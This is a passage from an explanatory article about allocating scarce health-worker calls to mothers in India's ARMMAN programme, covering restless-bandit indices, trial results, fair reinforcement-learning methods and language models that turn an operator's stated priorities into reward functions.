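If only next week mattered, the ranking would follow the rise and Lata would come second. Nisha comes second because the index also counts later weeks. Lata will probably start listening again by herself, so a call would only bring her back slightly sooner. Without a call, Nisha might not listen for months, but if a call does bring her back, she will probably keep listening. The index therefore gives weight to need only where it makes a call more useful.

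Choosing mothers only by next week's gain can do worse than choosing at random. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) found this in simulated populations that mixed mothers like Lata, who come back without a call, with mothers who may leave for good once they stop listening. The Whittle index did well throughout. In the real trial, 48% of mothers had less than a 20% chance of returning in any given week without a call.

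ARMMAN's earlier software did rank by need. Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, analysed the call records of more than 300,000 women to predict who might stop engaging. In a pilot, using those predictions to choose whom to contact improved engagement measures by 61%. The team then moved to restless bandits. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, give two drawbacks of predicting risk. The high-risk group can itself be far too large to call, and a one-off prediction doesn't account for the weeks that follow. These objections are practical and don't show that an operator would be wrong to put the mothers at greatest risk first. Researchers have since built some restless bandits that include fairness in the objective and others that staff can steer in plain language.

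### Learning what a call would do

A newly enrolled mother has no listening history, so SAHELI predicts her four transition probabilities from what health workers record at registration, such as her age, education, income, language and stage of pregnancy, and from the histories of earlier mothers. Those histories contain few live calls. In the training data for the second trial, which covered 19,944 mothers over five weeks, only 3% of the weekly transitions followed one.

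*Two-stage learning* first predicts the probabilities as accurately as possible and then computes the indices from them. In the first trial, the software sorted 4,238 mothers who had enrolled earlier into its 40 types by how they behaved without calls, then used new mothers' registration details to match them to a type. A later version used a neural network trained to make the recorded histories as probable as possible.

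Two-stage training tries to reduce errors for everybody, including errors that don't affect who gets a call. Suppose two models predict how much a call would help the three mothers, and the allocator simply rings the one with the largest predicted rise:

| Mother | True rise | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lata | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Meena | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Nisha | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
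| Average error | | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Model A is three times as accurate, but it sends the call to Lata. Model B exaggerates everything and still picks Meena.

*Decision-focused learning* instead trains the model on the quality of the choices its predictions lead to. The network predicts the probabilities, and the software uses them to compute the indices and select mothers. The software then uses past records to estimate how much engagement that selection would have produced, and adjusts the network to raise the estimate. This requires knowing how a small change in a predicted probability would change the estimate. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) showed that the Whittle index solves a set of linear equations, which lets software calculate its derivative. Choosing the top K is all or nothing, so training uses a smoothed version of that step. The method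 could handle hundreds of mothers, whereas the best earlier one was 100 times slower with just 20.

Verma, Mate and colleagues compared the two methods in the second trial in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (2023). They later recalculated the indices from the mothers' observed behaviour to see who should have been in the top K.

| Measure | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
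|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities, all mothers | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Average error, mothers who belonged in the top K | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of chosen mothers who belonged there | 22% | 41% |

The decision-focused model made worse predictions overall but chose the right mothers nearly twice as often. Most of its choices were still wrong by this measure. In simulations its advantage shrank as data grew, which makes sense because a model with perfect predictions would also rank mothers perfectly.

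Both methods assume that a mother's next week depends only on her current state and on whether she gets a call. Danassis and colleagues checked this against ARMMAN's records and found that it doesn't hold, evidently because a mother who has missed one week's messages differs from one who has missed six in a row. A model that used two weeks of history fitted the data about 10% better than one that used a single week, and a model that used seven weeks fitted up to 23% better.

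They propose replacing the two-state model with a forecast of how long each mother would keep listening if she received one call and if she received none. The allocator then ranks mothers by the ratio of the two durations. In an analysis of past data from 2,252 mothers, this method prevented 90.8% more drops in engagement than the Whittle index and reached more than twice as many mothers at high risk of dropping out. If a field trial confirmed this, ARMMAN could help more of the neediest mothers without reducing the total benefit.

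### Two trials of the calls

Both trials measured *engagement drops*. For each week, the researchers subtracted the number of mothers engaging that week from the number engaging at the start, then added up the differences. Preventing one drop means that one mother listens in one more week.

The first trial began in April 2021 and ran for seven weeks. Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups. Mothers in one group got calls from ARMMAN only if they requested them. In the other two, health workers called an average of 225 mothers a week, chosen by the Whittle index in one group and in order of enrolment in the other. The health workers did not know which group a mother belonged to.

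In the second trial, researchers randomly assigned 9,000 mothers who enrolled between April and June 2022 to three groups of 3,000. One group got no calls. In each of the other two, health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks. The researchers used two-stage learning to choose which mothers to call in one group and decision-focused learning in the other. They followed all three groups for another four weeks.

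| Trial | How the allocator chose | Drops prevented | p-value against no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whittle index, two-stage | 622 of 1,944 | 0.044 |
| First | Rotation | 101 of 1,944 | 0.740 |
| Second | Whittle index, decision-focused | 560 of 1,765 | 0.024 |
| Second | Whittle index, two-stage | 181 of 1,765 | 0.48 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the calls had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. In the first trial, the index cut engagement drops by 32.0% compared with no calls, with a p-value below 0.05. It also had 28.3% fewer drops than rotation, but with a p-value of 0.098, which Mate and colleagues call significant at a looser threshold of 0.1. The trial is therefore good evidence that calls chosen by the index are better than no calls, but weaker evidence that the index is better than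 rotation.

The index group received about 1,575 calls, so each call added roughly 0.4 weeks of listening during the trial, compared with about 0.06 weeks per call in the rotation group.

Two-stage learning did much worse in the second trial, where its effect was indistinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that health workers rang 60% of each group, compared with about 20% in the first trial, so it mattered less how mothers were ranked. Mothers called under decision-focused learning listened to each message for an average of 17 seconds longer in the two weeks after the call than in the two weeks before. In the two-stage group, the increase was 7 seconds. *Decisions and Deployment* says at one point that decision-focused learning prevented 560 more drops than two-stage learning, but in the original trial report, 560 is the difference from making no calls. The difference between the two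 methods is 379.

The p-values are also a problem, because standard tests assume that one mother's outcome doesn't depend on who else is in her group. Under a ranking it does, since a mother loses her call if enough others rank above her. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) develops tests that allow for this. The method compares mothers who got a call with those in the no-call group whom the same ranking would have chosen. This leaves out mothers the ranking would never have picked, who add only noise.

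When Boehmer and colleagues reanalysed the second trial, they could not show that two-stage calls had a positive effect on average. The average effect of decision-focused calls was borderline, with the lower end of its 95% confidence interval around zero. The effect was clearer among mothers the allocator chose early, and was significant and positive both for those called in the first week and for everyone called in the first five weeks. A good ranking should produce this pattern because it puts the mothers who would gain most first. The benefits also seemed to last when the researchers extended the follow-up from 10 weeks to 25.

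### Who got the calls

In the first week of the first trial, all of the index's calls went to mothers who were not engaging, compared with 64% of rotation's calls. By the seventh week, 31.2% of the non-engaging mothers selected by the index were engaging, compared with 13.7% of those selected by rotation. The index's first-week calls went to only four of the 40 types of mother, all with a good chance of responding, while rotation's calls went to 20 types. The index could therefore pass over a mother like Nisha because of her type, even if she was in obvious trouble.

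The report on the second trial is somewhat reassuring, since decision-focused learning improved listening most at the bottom of the range. But the report ranked mothers by how much they listened during the trial, so it shows that the least engaged tenth of the decision-focused group listened more than the least engaged tenth of the no-call group. The mothers in these tenths may not be the ones who were listening least when the trial began.

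The second trial left mothers out of the ranking if they had not listened to any automated calls in the previous 30 days, in order to exclude wrong or disconnected numbers. This is a sensible way to save health workers' time, but it also excludes mothers who have lost access to the family phone.

SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022. At the start of each week it produced a list of mothers to call, and an app divided the list at random among the available health workers, who tried each number up to three times. In 2023 its developers expected to serve a million mothers by the end of the year. *Decisions and Deployment* reports that SAHELI had served more than 350,000 when the project finished in summer 2025. The programme made 1,000 calls a week, so that total must include many mothers whom SAHELI ranked but never selected.

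Some improvements don't require choosing between mothers. Kilkari, the Indian government's programme of automated health calls, rings mothers at random times. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of bandit that learns when each mother is likely to answer. Mothers picked up 46.3% of call attempts, a small gain over the 44.8% under random timing (p = 0.0006).

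### Whether the calls changed health behaviour

Listening matters to ARMMAN because it should lead to healthier mothers and babies. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) made a first attempt to measure this. It found encouraging trends in what mothers knew, but no statistically significant effect.

*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 34,453 mothers, who enrolled in three monthly cohorts in late 2023. In one half, decision-focused learning chose which mothers got live calls, and the other half got none. The software also ranked the mothers in the no-call half, so the researchers could compare each mother who got a call with one from that half whose index was almost the same. Average listening rose by 3.6% among the mothers who got calls and fell by 8.5% among their counterparts.

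Interviewers who did not know which group a mother was in then completed 1,554 interviews. The paper says that the survey had 23 questions and gives results for 22 of them. It highlights three, using the first two cohorts only:

| Answer | No call | Live call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
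| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three results as statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The other two are weaker evidence than they appear, because about one of the 22 questions would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and the paper mentions no correction for this. The simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.0023, which none of the three meets. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to its mothers already listening more, which is plausible, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the result.

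The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret. The paper presents it as a sign that mothers knew more about their babies' health, yet 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. The scoring gave credit for a weight of at least 2.5 kg, the usual cut-off for low birth weight. The difference may therefore mean that the babies were heavier, which would be a more important finding, or it may be due to chance.

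The two groups also differed in a way that matching may not have corrected. Of the chosen mothers, the survey included only the roughly 77% who had answered the health worker's call. The no-call group could not be filtered in the same way, and mothers who answer such calls may also be more likely to take their tablets.

Even if the calcium result is real, the trial doesn't establish that the ranking caused it, because it compared SAHELI's calls with no calls. A conversation with a health worker might have helped whichever mothers ARMMAN rang. Separating the effect of the ranking from the effect of the calls would require a third group, in which ARMMAN made the same number of calls to mothers chosen at random.

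## Training an agent to share fairly over time

SAHELI's objective gives a week of listening the same value whether the mother has listened for months or has just started. An operator who cares how those weeks are spread across mothers needs a different welfare function and must apply it to a long series of decisions. The usual tool is *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. By trial and error, it learns a policy that earns a high reward over time.

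The reward is normally a single number, but an allocator can receive a list of rewards, one for each recipient. Recipient i's *return*, Rᵢ, is the sum of her rewards over time. Her *expected return*, E[Rᵢ], is the average of that return over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The allocator seeks a policy that maximizes the welfare function W, applied to all the recipients' returns.

### Why welfare doesn't add up week by week

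Reinforcement learning defines the value of a state as the reward from the next action plus the value of the state that follows, so the agent can improve its estimates one step at a time. This works for the utilitarian rule because the sum of all recipients' totals equals the sum of all weekly totals.

Adding up each week's lowest reward doesn't work for maximin, which aims to maximize the lowest total reward, or return, that any user ends up with. Suppose an allocator has one item a week for two weeks, and each item is worth 1 to whichever of Ana or Ben gets it. Ana gets the first and Ben the second. The lower reward is 0 in both weeks, so the weekly minimums add up to 0. But both people end with a return of 1, so the minimum return is 1.

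The right choice also depends on who received what earlier. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which one recipient has 10 units so far, the other has 2, and the allocator has one more to give. With generalised Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, giving it to the poorer recipient scores 5.33 and giving it to the richer one scores 5.00. Swapping their past totals would reverse the best choice, even if nothing else changed. A policy that sees only the current situation can't tell the two cases apart.

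The remedy is to add everyone's running totals to the state and to reward the agent at each step for the rise in welfare:

reward = W(running totals after the step) − W(running totals before it)

These rewards add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, so the shortcut works again. With Ana and Ben under maximin, the agent earns 0 for the first item and 1 for the second. But the agent now has far more states to learn about. If each of ten recipients could have received between 0 and 20 units, there are nearly 17 trillion combinations of running totals.

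### Fair before the draw or after it

Now suppose there is only one item, and a coin toss decides whether Ana or Ben gets it. Each has an expected utility of 0.5, so the minimum of their expected utilities is 0.5. However the coin lands, though, one of them gets nothing. The minimum is therefore always 0, and so is its expected value. These are two different objectives:

- *Welfare of expected returns*, W(E[R₁], …, E[Rₙ]), measures how fair people's prospects are before the draw.
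- *Expected welfare*, E[W(R₁, …, Rₙ)], measures how fair the results are after it, averaged over the possible draws.

Expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns are the same under the utilitarian rule, so SAHELI's design did not require a choice between them. Under maximin, the generalised Gini function and the logarithmic form of Nash welfare, expected welfare can never be the higher of the two. A policy that scores well on results therefore scores at least as well on prospects, but a policy can score well on prospects and worse on results, as in the coin example.

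*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent should optimise the welfare of expected returns, because expected welfare can't guarantee fair treatment. For example, in the single toss, expected welfare under maximin is 0 whether the allocator tosses a coin or hands the item to Ana, so maximising it gives the allocator no reason to toss.

Over two weeks, the argument favours expected welfare instead. If the allocator tosses a coin each week, each person expects one item, so the minimum expected return is 1. But half the time one person gets both items, so expected welfare, which is the expected minimum return, is only 0.5. If they take turns, both measures are 1. Only expected welfare favours taking turns, which most people would probably consider fairer.

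Neither objective guarantees an individual recipient any particular result. The operator can only tell a mother who never got a call that her prospects were fair, under the first objective, or that results tend to be even, under the second.

### Training on a generalised Gini function

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* applies the generalised Gini function to expected returns, so it judges fairness by what recipients can expect on average rather than by what they receive in a single run. Its agent uses one neural network, which takes in the current state and a set of weights and estimates every recipient's future reward for each possible action. The agent trains with many randomly chosen sets of weights, so an operator can choose or change the weights later without training a new policy.

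The method uses a mathematical property of the Gini function, that every fair policy also maximises some fixed weighted sum of returns. Unlike the Gini function, such a sum can be added up step by step. But a policy that maximises it isn't necessarily fair. In the coin example the weights are equal, so always giving the item to Ana scores as well as tossing the coin.

The paper also shows that policies can be fairer if they use chance or take past rewards into account. If the situation is the same every week, an agent that does neither will choose the same person every time. Tossing a coin makes people's chances more equal, and a record of past rewards lets the agent alternate between people.

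A comparison in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* shows the drawbacks Gini training can have. In the test game, an agent moves around a grid harvesting four crops, which stand in for recipients and differ in value and in how fast they regrow. The researchers trained agents with three standard algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN), first on the total reward and then on a generalised Gini function. They also adjusted the agents trained on the total reward while those agents were running, using a method described below. The first number in each cell is the total reward, and the second is the reward from the worst-off crop.

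| Algorithm | Trained on the total | Trained on generalised Gini | Trained on the total, then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 / 0.01 | 483 / 52.12 | 804 / 0.03 |
| A2C | 600 / 0.01 | 614 / 0.00 | 695 / 0.02 |
| DQN | 530 / 0.09 | 619 / 0.05 | 639 / 0.22 |

With PPO, Gini training raised the worst-off crop from almost nothing to 52, as intended, while the total fell by 31%. With the other two algorithms, the total rose but the worst-off crop still got almost nothing. Choosing a fair objective therefore doesn't guarantee a fair policy, because the agent also has to learn to achieve that objective.

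### Adjusting a trained policy while it runs

An operator may already have a policy that maximises the total and not want to train another. The method in the last column, published in August 2026, leaves that policy unchanged and adds a second, smaller network called QFair. The researchers train QFair on records of the original policy's behaviour, with some random actions mixed in. It takes in the current state and everyone's running totals, and estimates how much each action would add to welfare by the end. The agent then changes the probability of each action:

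new probability ∝ old probability × exp(c × QFair's score)

When c is 0 the policy stays as it was, and a higher c gives fairness more influence.

The adjusted agents earned higher totals than the originals with all three algorithms. No policy can beat the best possible total, so the original agents must have fallen short of it, and the adjustment corrected some of their mistakes. The higher totals therefore don't show that fairness requires no sacrifice in the total. The worst-off crop gained almost nothing. But in a simpler test, which involved managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted agents protected the smaller population better than either alternative and achieved a competitive total.

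QFair's stated goal is the welfare of expected returns, but the rewards it learns from add up to expected welfare. Its training therefore concerns the returns recipients actually receive, while the paper's welfare scores are calculated from each recipient's average return and so measure what recipients can expect beforehand.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, need no second network. Their method, GIFF, starts from existing estimates of how much each recipient would gain in the long run from each option. It changes each estimate to

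(1 − f) × gain + f × (fairness gain + d × correction)

and then chooses the feasible allocation with the highest total. The fairness gain is how much the option would improve a fairness measure, given what everyone has received so far. The correction is negative if a typical rival would improve fairness more by having the same resource. The operator sets f and d.

A task in which four agents share one job for 100 rounds shows why the correction matters. Whoever holds the job earns 1 per round, but no one earns anything in a round spent handing it over. If one agent keeps the job, the total is 100 and the other three get nothing. Constant turn-taking is fair but cuts the total to 50. The best fair plan has few handovers and gives each agent 24, for a total of 96.

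Without the correction, the agent holding the job never gives it up. Its pay always counts as an improvement in fairness, however rich it already is, because the measures used in this test go up whenever anybody gains. With the correction, Kumar and Yeoh found settings that came close to the best plan while giving up about 4% of the total. They found these settings by trying many values of f and d, which would require a reliable simulator in a real programme.

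GIFF uses the payoffs people have received, so it is aimed at fair results after the draw, but it doesn't guarantee them to anyone. Kumar and Yeoh prove the narrower result that adding up the separate fairness gains never overstates the real improvement, provided the estimated gains are exact and nobody's payoff falls. This holds for maximin, the generalised Gini function, alpha-fairness and variance.

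Another test of GIFF simulated 1,000 ride-sharing vehicles serving real morning requests in Manhattan. GIFF gave a better trade-off between equal treatment and requests served than an earlier method designed for ride-sharing. When the operator put a high weight on fairness, one version of the earlier method made drivers' trips more unequal than they were with no adjustment.

### Equitable restless bandits

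*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) adds fairness to the model that SAHELI uses. It divides recipients into groups and splits the budget fairly between the groups. Within each group, the allocator still helps the people with the highest Whittle index.

In one of their examples, two groups share two units of budget. With b units, the first group's expected return is 2b + 1 and the second's is 4(b + 1).

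| Rule | Units for each group | Returns | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0, 2 | 1, 12 | 13 |
| Nash welfare | 1, 1 | 3, 8 | 11 |
| Maximin | 2, 0 | 5, 4 | 9 |

For maximin, the allocator repeatedly gives one unit to the group with the lowest average return. The first group starts at 1 and the second at 4, so the first gets a unit and rises to 3. It is still behind, so it gets the other unit too. This procedure is called *water-filling* because it raises the lowest level first.

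For Nash welfare, each unit goes to the group whose return would rise by the largest percentage. The first unit would triple the first group's return and double the second group's, so it goes to the first group. The next unit would raise the first group's return by 67% and the second group's by 100%, so it goes to the second group.

Nash welfare favours small groups, because one call makes a larger percentage difference to a group of five than to a group of 25. Dividing each group's return by its size doesn't help, because rescaling a group's return doesn't change which allocation has the highest Nash welfare. Killian and colleagues instead pad the smaller groups with copies of their own members until all the groups are the same size. They split the budget between these groups, then scale each group's share back to its real size. The method relies on an assumption about how returns grow with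 group size, which they did not prove but which held in their experiments.

Computing a group's best possible return is itself too hard, so both procedures use an estimate that may be too high. The proven limit on the error is loose. For 100 similar people, 30 interventions a round and 20 rounds, it allows an error of up to 1,400 when the highest possible return is 2,000. The evidence that the method works therefore comes mainly from simulations:

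- **Maternal health.** The allocator could call 60 of 200 mothers in each round, and the groups differed in how likely a call was to help. The fair policies reduced the total by at most 15% and made the groups' average outcomes two to four times more equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient.
- **Diabetes care.** The allocator had 75 interventions a round for 300 patients, grouped by age and sex. When the reward was blood-sugar control alone, or gave equal weight to blood sugar and staying in the programme, the fair policies achieved almost the same total as the utilitarian one.
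- **An artificial test.** Two of five groups barely responded to help. With a large budget, maximin spent heavily on them for little benefit, while the size-adjusted Nash policy gave more to groups that it could help.

In the maternal-health simulation, the allocator could call 30% of mothers in each round. ARMMAN can call only 0.5% of its mothers in a week, so the 15% figure may not apply to its programme.

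Both rules optimise welfare computed from each group's expected return. In a large group, the average result is usually close to the expected one, so the difference between expected and actual results matters less than it did for Ana and Ben. But the rules assess welfare by group, so a mother whose index is low compared with others in her group may never get a call, even if her group does well.

### A guaranteed minimum of service

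*Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) keeps the utilitarian objective but requires the allocator to serve each person at least η times in any period of L rounds. In the paper's simulation of 100 people with ten interventions a round, almost half received no interventions in 1,000 rounds under the ordinary Whittle index, while 30% received more than 50. Li and Varakantham worry that someone who gets no help may end up in a state where help does little good, which lowers her ranking further.

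In Li and Varakantham's version of the algorithm, the allocator ranks people by index as usual, but someone about to miss her minimum takes the place of the lowest-ranked person due to be served. They prove that waiting until this last moment is optimal under certain conditions. An operator would still need to stagger people's deadlines, because more than K people could otherwise fall due in the same round.

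The guarantee holds both before and after the draw, and a recipient can check it by counting her own calls. It ensures that she receives service, but not that she benefits from it. Killian and colleagues object that equal service can waste resources on people who would do well without it, leaving less for those who need more than the minimum.

Li and Varakantham report that a loose constraint lowers performance only slightly compared with an allocator that can see everyone's state and has no minimum to meet. The drop is significant when L is 15 and η is 2, but that constraint is impossible to satisfy, because serving 100 people twice each takes 200 interventions and 15 rounds provide only 150. Their feasibility test, K × L > N × (η − 1) for N people, fits a weaker rule better. When η is 2, passing it means only that there are enough interventions to serve everyone once every L rounds.

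By the same arithmetic, ARMMAN could not guarantee each mother a useful minimum number of calls, because it would need nearly four years to call every mother once. The operator could instead guarantee a minimum for each region or community, which the method also allows.

### When recipients are alike

Fairness doesn't always need its own objective or constraint, although all these methods are based on the assumption that it does. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) proves that if recipients are alike, an allocator can be fair by maximising the average, as long as two people who swapped situations would also swap their chances of being served.

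Their model has a central platform, such as a taxi company, and n participants, such as its drivers. The allocator maximises

V₀ + θ × W(V₁, …, Vₙ)

where V₀ is the platform's expected return, V₁ to Vₙ are the participants' expected returns, and θ is the weight on their welfare. W must satisfy four conditions. It never falls when someone gains, and it ignores who is who. It is *concave*, so a mixture of two sets of returns scores at least as well as the average of their separate scores. Finally, if everybody has the same return, W equals that return. Maximin and the generalised Gini function qualify if the Gini weights add up to 1, and so do suitably rescaled versions of Nash welfare and the alpha-fair functions. Counting how many people pass a threshold doesn't qualify, and neither does giving particular people extra weight.

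Participants are alike if they have the same possible states, actions, rewards and chances of moving between states. They must also have the same prospects at the start, and their effect on the platform must not depend on which of them does what. The proof then has four steps:

1. Take any policy and relabel the participants in every possible way. Each version gives the same set of returns to different people, so the average and the platform's return stay the same.
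2. Combine all these versions into one policy, in effect by drawing the labels at random. Everyone's expected return is now the average. If the original policy gave Ana 9 and Ben 1, both now expect 5.
3. Because W is concave and ignores labels, this equal outcome scores at least as well as the original. Its score is simply the average, so no policy's welfare can be higher than its average return.
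4. A symmetric policy that maximises the platform's return plus θ times the average therefore also maximises the fair objective, because everyone's expected return under it is equal.

The same policy is optimal for every W that meets the conditions, so the operator doesn't have to choose between maximin and Nash welfare. The result also makes the problem much smaller, because the allocator needs to know only how many participants are in each state, not which ones. For 100 machines with three possible states, this reduces the number of combinations from about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 5,151.

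The theorem concerns prospects before the draw. Tossing a coin for the single item satisfies it, although either Ana or Ben still ends up with nothing. Over two weeks, two separate tosses and one toss to decide who goes first are equivalent under the theorem.

Tu and colleagues tested the approach on machines that wear out, where the allocator can replace only a limited number at a time. They trained their agent on the average alone and then scored it with a generalised Gini function. With five machines and two different cost structures, the scores were:

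| Policy | Exponential costs | Quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Trained on the average, five machines only | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Trained on the average, two to five machines | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Whittle index | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Replace each machine in turn | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Replace the most worn machine first | 10.01 | 9.25 |

The last two policies did worse than the utilitarian ones on a measure of fairness, even though they look fair. Replacing machines in turn, which Tu and colleagues base on the minimum-service idea, spends money on machines that don't need replacing yet. Replacing the most worn machine first helps the worst-off machine at each moment but lowers returns for all of them in the long run.

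The second test used New York taxi records to simulate a company that sets prices and sends drivers to passengers. Across fleets of 60 to 300 taxis in 15 zones, the agent scored 19% to 26% higher on the combined objective than one that also learned prices but planned each dispatch separately. It also scored much higher than a rule that gave rides to the lowest-earning drivers first, but that comparison is less informative because the rule charged a high fixed price that drove passengers away.

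The agent decides how many taxis to send to each zone, and a separate step chooses which taxis go. In a smaller, four-zone simulation, Tu and colleagues compared assigning the jobs at random with always choosing the taxis with the lowest ID numbers. Choosing by ID number gave a similar average score but a clearly lower Gini score. With random assignment and ten taxis, the objective was 72.2 using drivers' average return and 70.6 using the Gini function. In theory the two should be equal, so the gap probably reflects the limited number of simulated trips.

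The theorem doesn't hold when recipients differ. Suppose a weekly item is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Maximising the average always gives the item to Ben, so the average is 1.5 per person each week and Ana gets nothing. The best policy for the worst-off person gives it to Ana three-quarters of the time, so each person expects 0.75 a week, half the previous average. Relabelling changes the average here because an item loses two-thirds of its value when it moves from Ben to Ana.

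Mothers in ARMMAN's programme differ in this way. Two mothers who respond identically to calls are not alike in the theorem's sense if the allocator knows from the start that one is listening and the other isn't, because their prospects differ. Tu and colleagues suggest sorting recipients into types and treating people symmetrically within each type, but they do not specify how to weigh one type against another.

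## Turning an operator's stated priorities into an objective

The operator decides how to weigh one type of recipient against another, and usually states that decision in words. A programme manager might tell the allocator to "favour older mothers without neglecting low-income ones". Somebody then has to turn that sentence into numbers, and researchers have been trying language models for this since 2024.

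The obvious place to put the numbers is the reward. If the operator counts an older mother's week of listening as w instead of 1, her Whittle index also becomes w times as large. In the earlier example, Meena's index was 0.59 and Nisha's was 0.14, so Meena got the only call. Suppose Nisha is an older mother and Meena isn't. Counting Nisha's weeks double raises her index to 0.28, so Meena still gets the call, while counting them five times raises it to 0.69 and Nisha gets it instead. Both weights are consistent with the manager's sentence. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) gives "prioritize older individuals" as an example of how ambiguous such objectives tend to be.

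### Writing the reward as code

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes an earlier system, Eureka, in which a language model writes reward programs, trains an agent on each one and revises them in light of the results. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, brought this approach to ARMMAN's problem. Their system works in a loop:

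1. The operator types a priority. The software adds a list of what the charity knows about each mother, such as her age group and income bracket, and tells the language model how to format its code.
2. The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, writes two candidate reward functions.
3. The software trains a policy on each candidate and simulates the calls.
4. It tabulates what share of all the listening came from each age, education and income group.
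5. The language model reads these tables and picks the candidate that best fits the priority. The software puts that candidate in the prompt for the next round as an example to improve on.

Behari and colleagues ran two rounds for each of 16 priorities, in a simulation based on the records of 7,668 mothers. For each priority, they wrote the reward they had in mind, withheld it from the language model, and used it to score the results. A score of 0 matches a policy that calls mothers at random, and a score of 1 matches a policy trained on the researchers' reward. ARMMAN's usual objective, which treats all mothers alike, averaged 0.57. The language model's first attempts averaged 0.87, and the full loop averaged 0.93 and beat the usual objective on all 16 priorities.

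The code is less reassuring than the scores. When the priority was older mothers, the researchers' reward made a week of listening worth 21 times as much from a mother in the oldest group as from anyone else. In the example they print, the language model's first attempt made it worth only 1.7 times as much, and its revision lowered that to 1.2 times.

The loop also can't correct a misunderstanding. One priority concerned "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant those who rely on a husband's or relative's phone. The language model first selected mothers who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or took calls in the evening. After revision, it selected those who used a husband's phone and had enrolled through certain organisations. The simulation shows only which groups gained, so it can't establish which group the operator meant, and the same language model interprets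 the priority both when it writes the code and when it judges the outcome. Behari and colleagues recommend that health experts check the tables and intervene.

### Scoring each priority separately

When an operator states two priorities, the language model also has to trade one off against the other. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the Decision-Language Model did this erratically. Sometimes it strongly favoured one group, and sometimes it picked a reward even though another candidate was better for both groups.

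Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, takes the final choice away from the language model. A *generator* runs the same kind of loop for five rounds, producing four candidate reward functions in each, and keeps all 20. An *adjudicator* then scores every candidate against every priority and combines the scores with a welfare function the operator has chosen. The name comes from social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, because the priorities correspond to voters and the reward functions to the candidates they vote on.

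The adjudicator can get its scores in two ways. The *simulator scorer* has the Decision-Language Model write a reward for one priority alone, such as older mothers. It then simulates each candidate's policy and measures the percentage change in that reward relative to the usual objective. The *language-model scorer* needs less computation. It shows a language model the candidate and its simulated results, and asks for a rating from 1 to 5.

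Suppose the manager's sentence about older and low-income mothers produces four candidates with these scores:

| Candidate | Older mothers | Low-income mothers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30% | +2% | 32 | 60 | 2 |
| B | +18% | +9% | 27 | 162 | 9 |
| C | +11% | +10% | 21 | 110 | 10 |
| D | +9% | +6% | 15 | 54 | 6 |

The utilitarian rule picks A, Nash welfare picks B and maximin picks C. None of them can pick D, because B and C are both better than D for every group.

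Maximin protects the worst-served priority here, not necessarily the worst-off mother, and a mother who belongs to neither group isn't represented at all. The utilitarian choice also depends on wording. If the manager mentions low-income mothers twice in slightly different terms, the sums for A, B and C become 34, 36 and 31, and the utilitarian rule switches to B. Maximin still picks C, since repeating a score doesn't change the minimum.

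"Without neglecting" in the manager's sentence may also mean only that low-income mothers should be no worse off than before, a reading that none of the three rules captures. In that case, A is the right choice because it helps older mothers most among the candidates that leave low-income mothers no worse off. The adjudicator treats every clause as naming something to increase, though the operator can give clauses different weights.

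Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the welfare lost to inaccurate scores. If every score is between r and 1/r times its true value, the chosen candidate has at least r² of the best available welfare. One factor of r accounts for the best candidate being underrated, and the other for the chosen one being overrated. With r = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. But the proof assumes that all scores are positive, so it doesn't apply when scores are percentage changes and some group loses. Nash welfare also needs positive scores, because it multiplies them, and two losses would give a positive product.

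### What happened when two priorities competed

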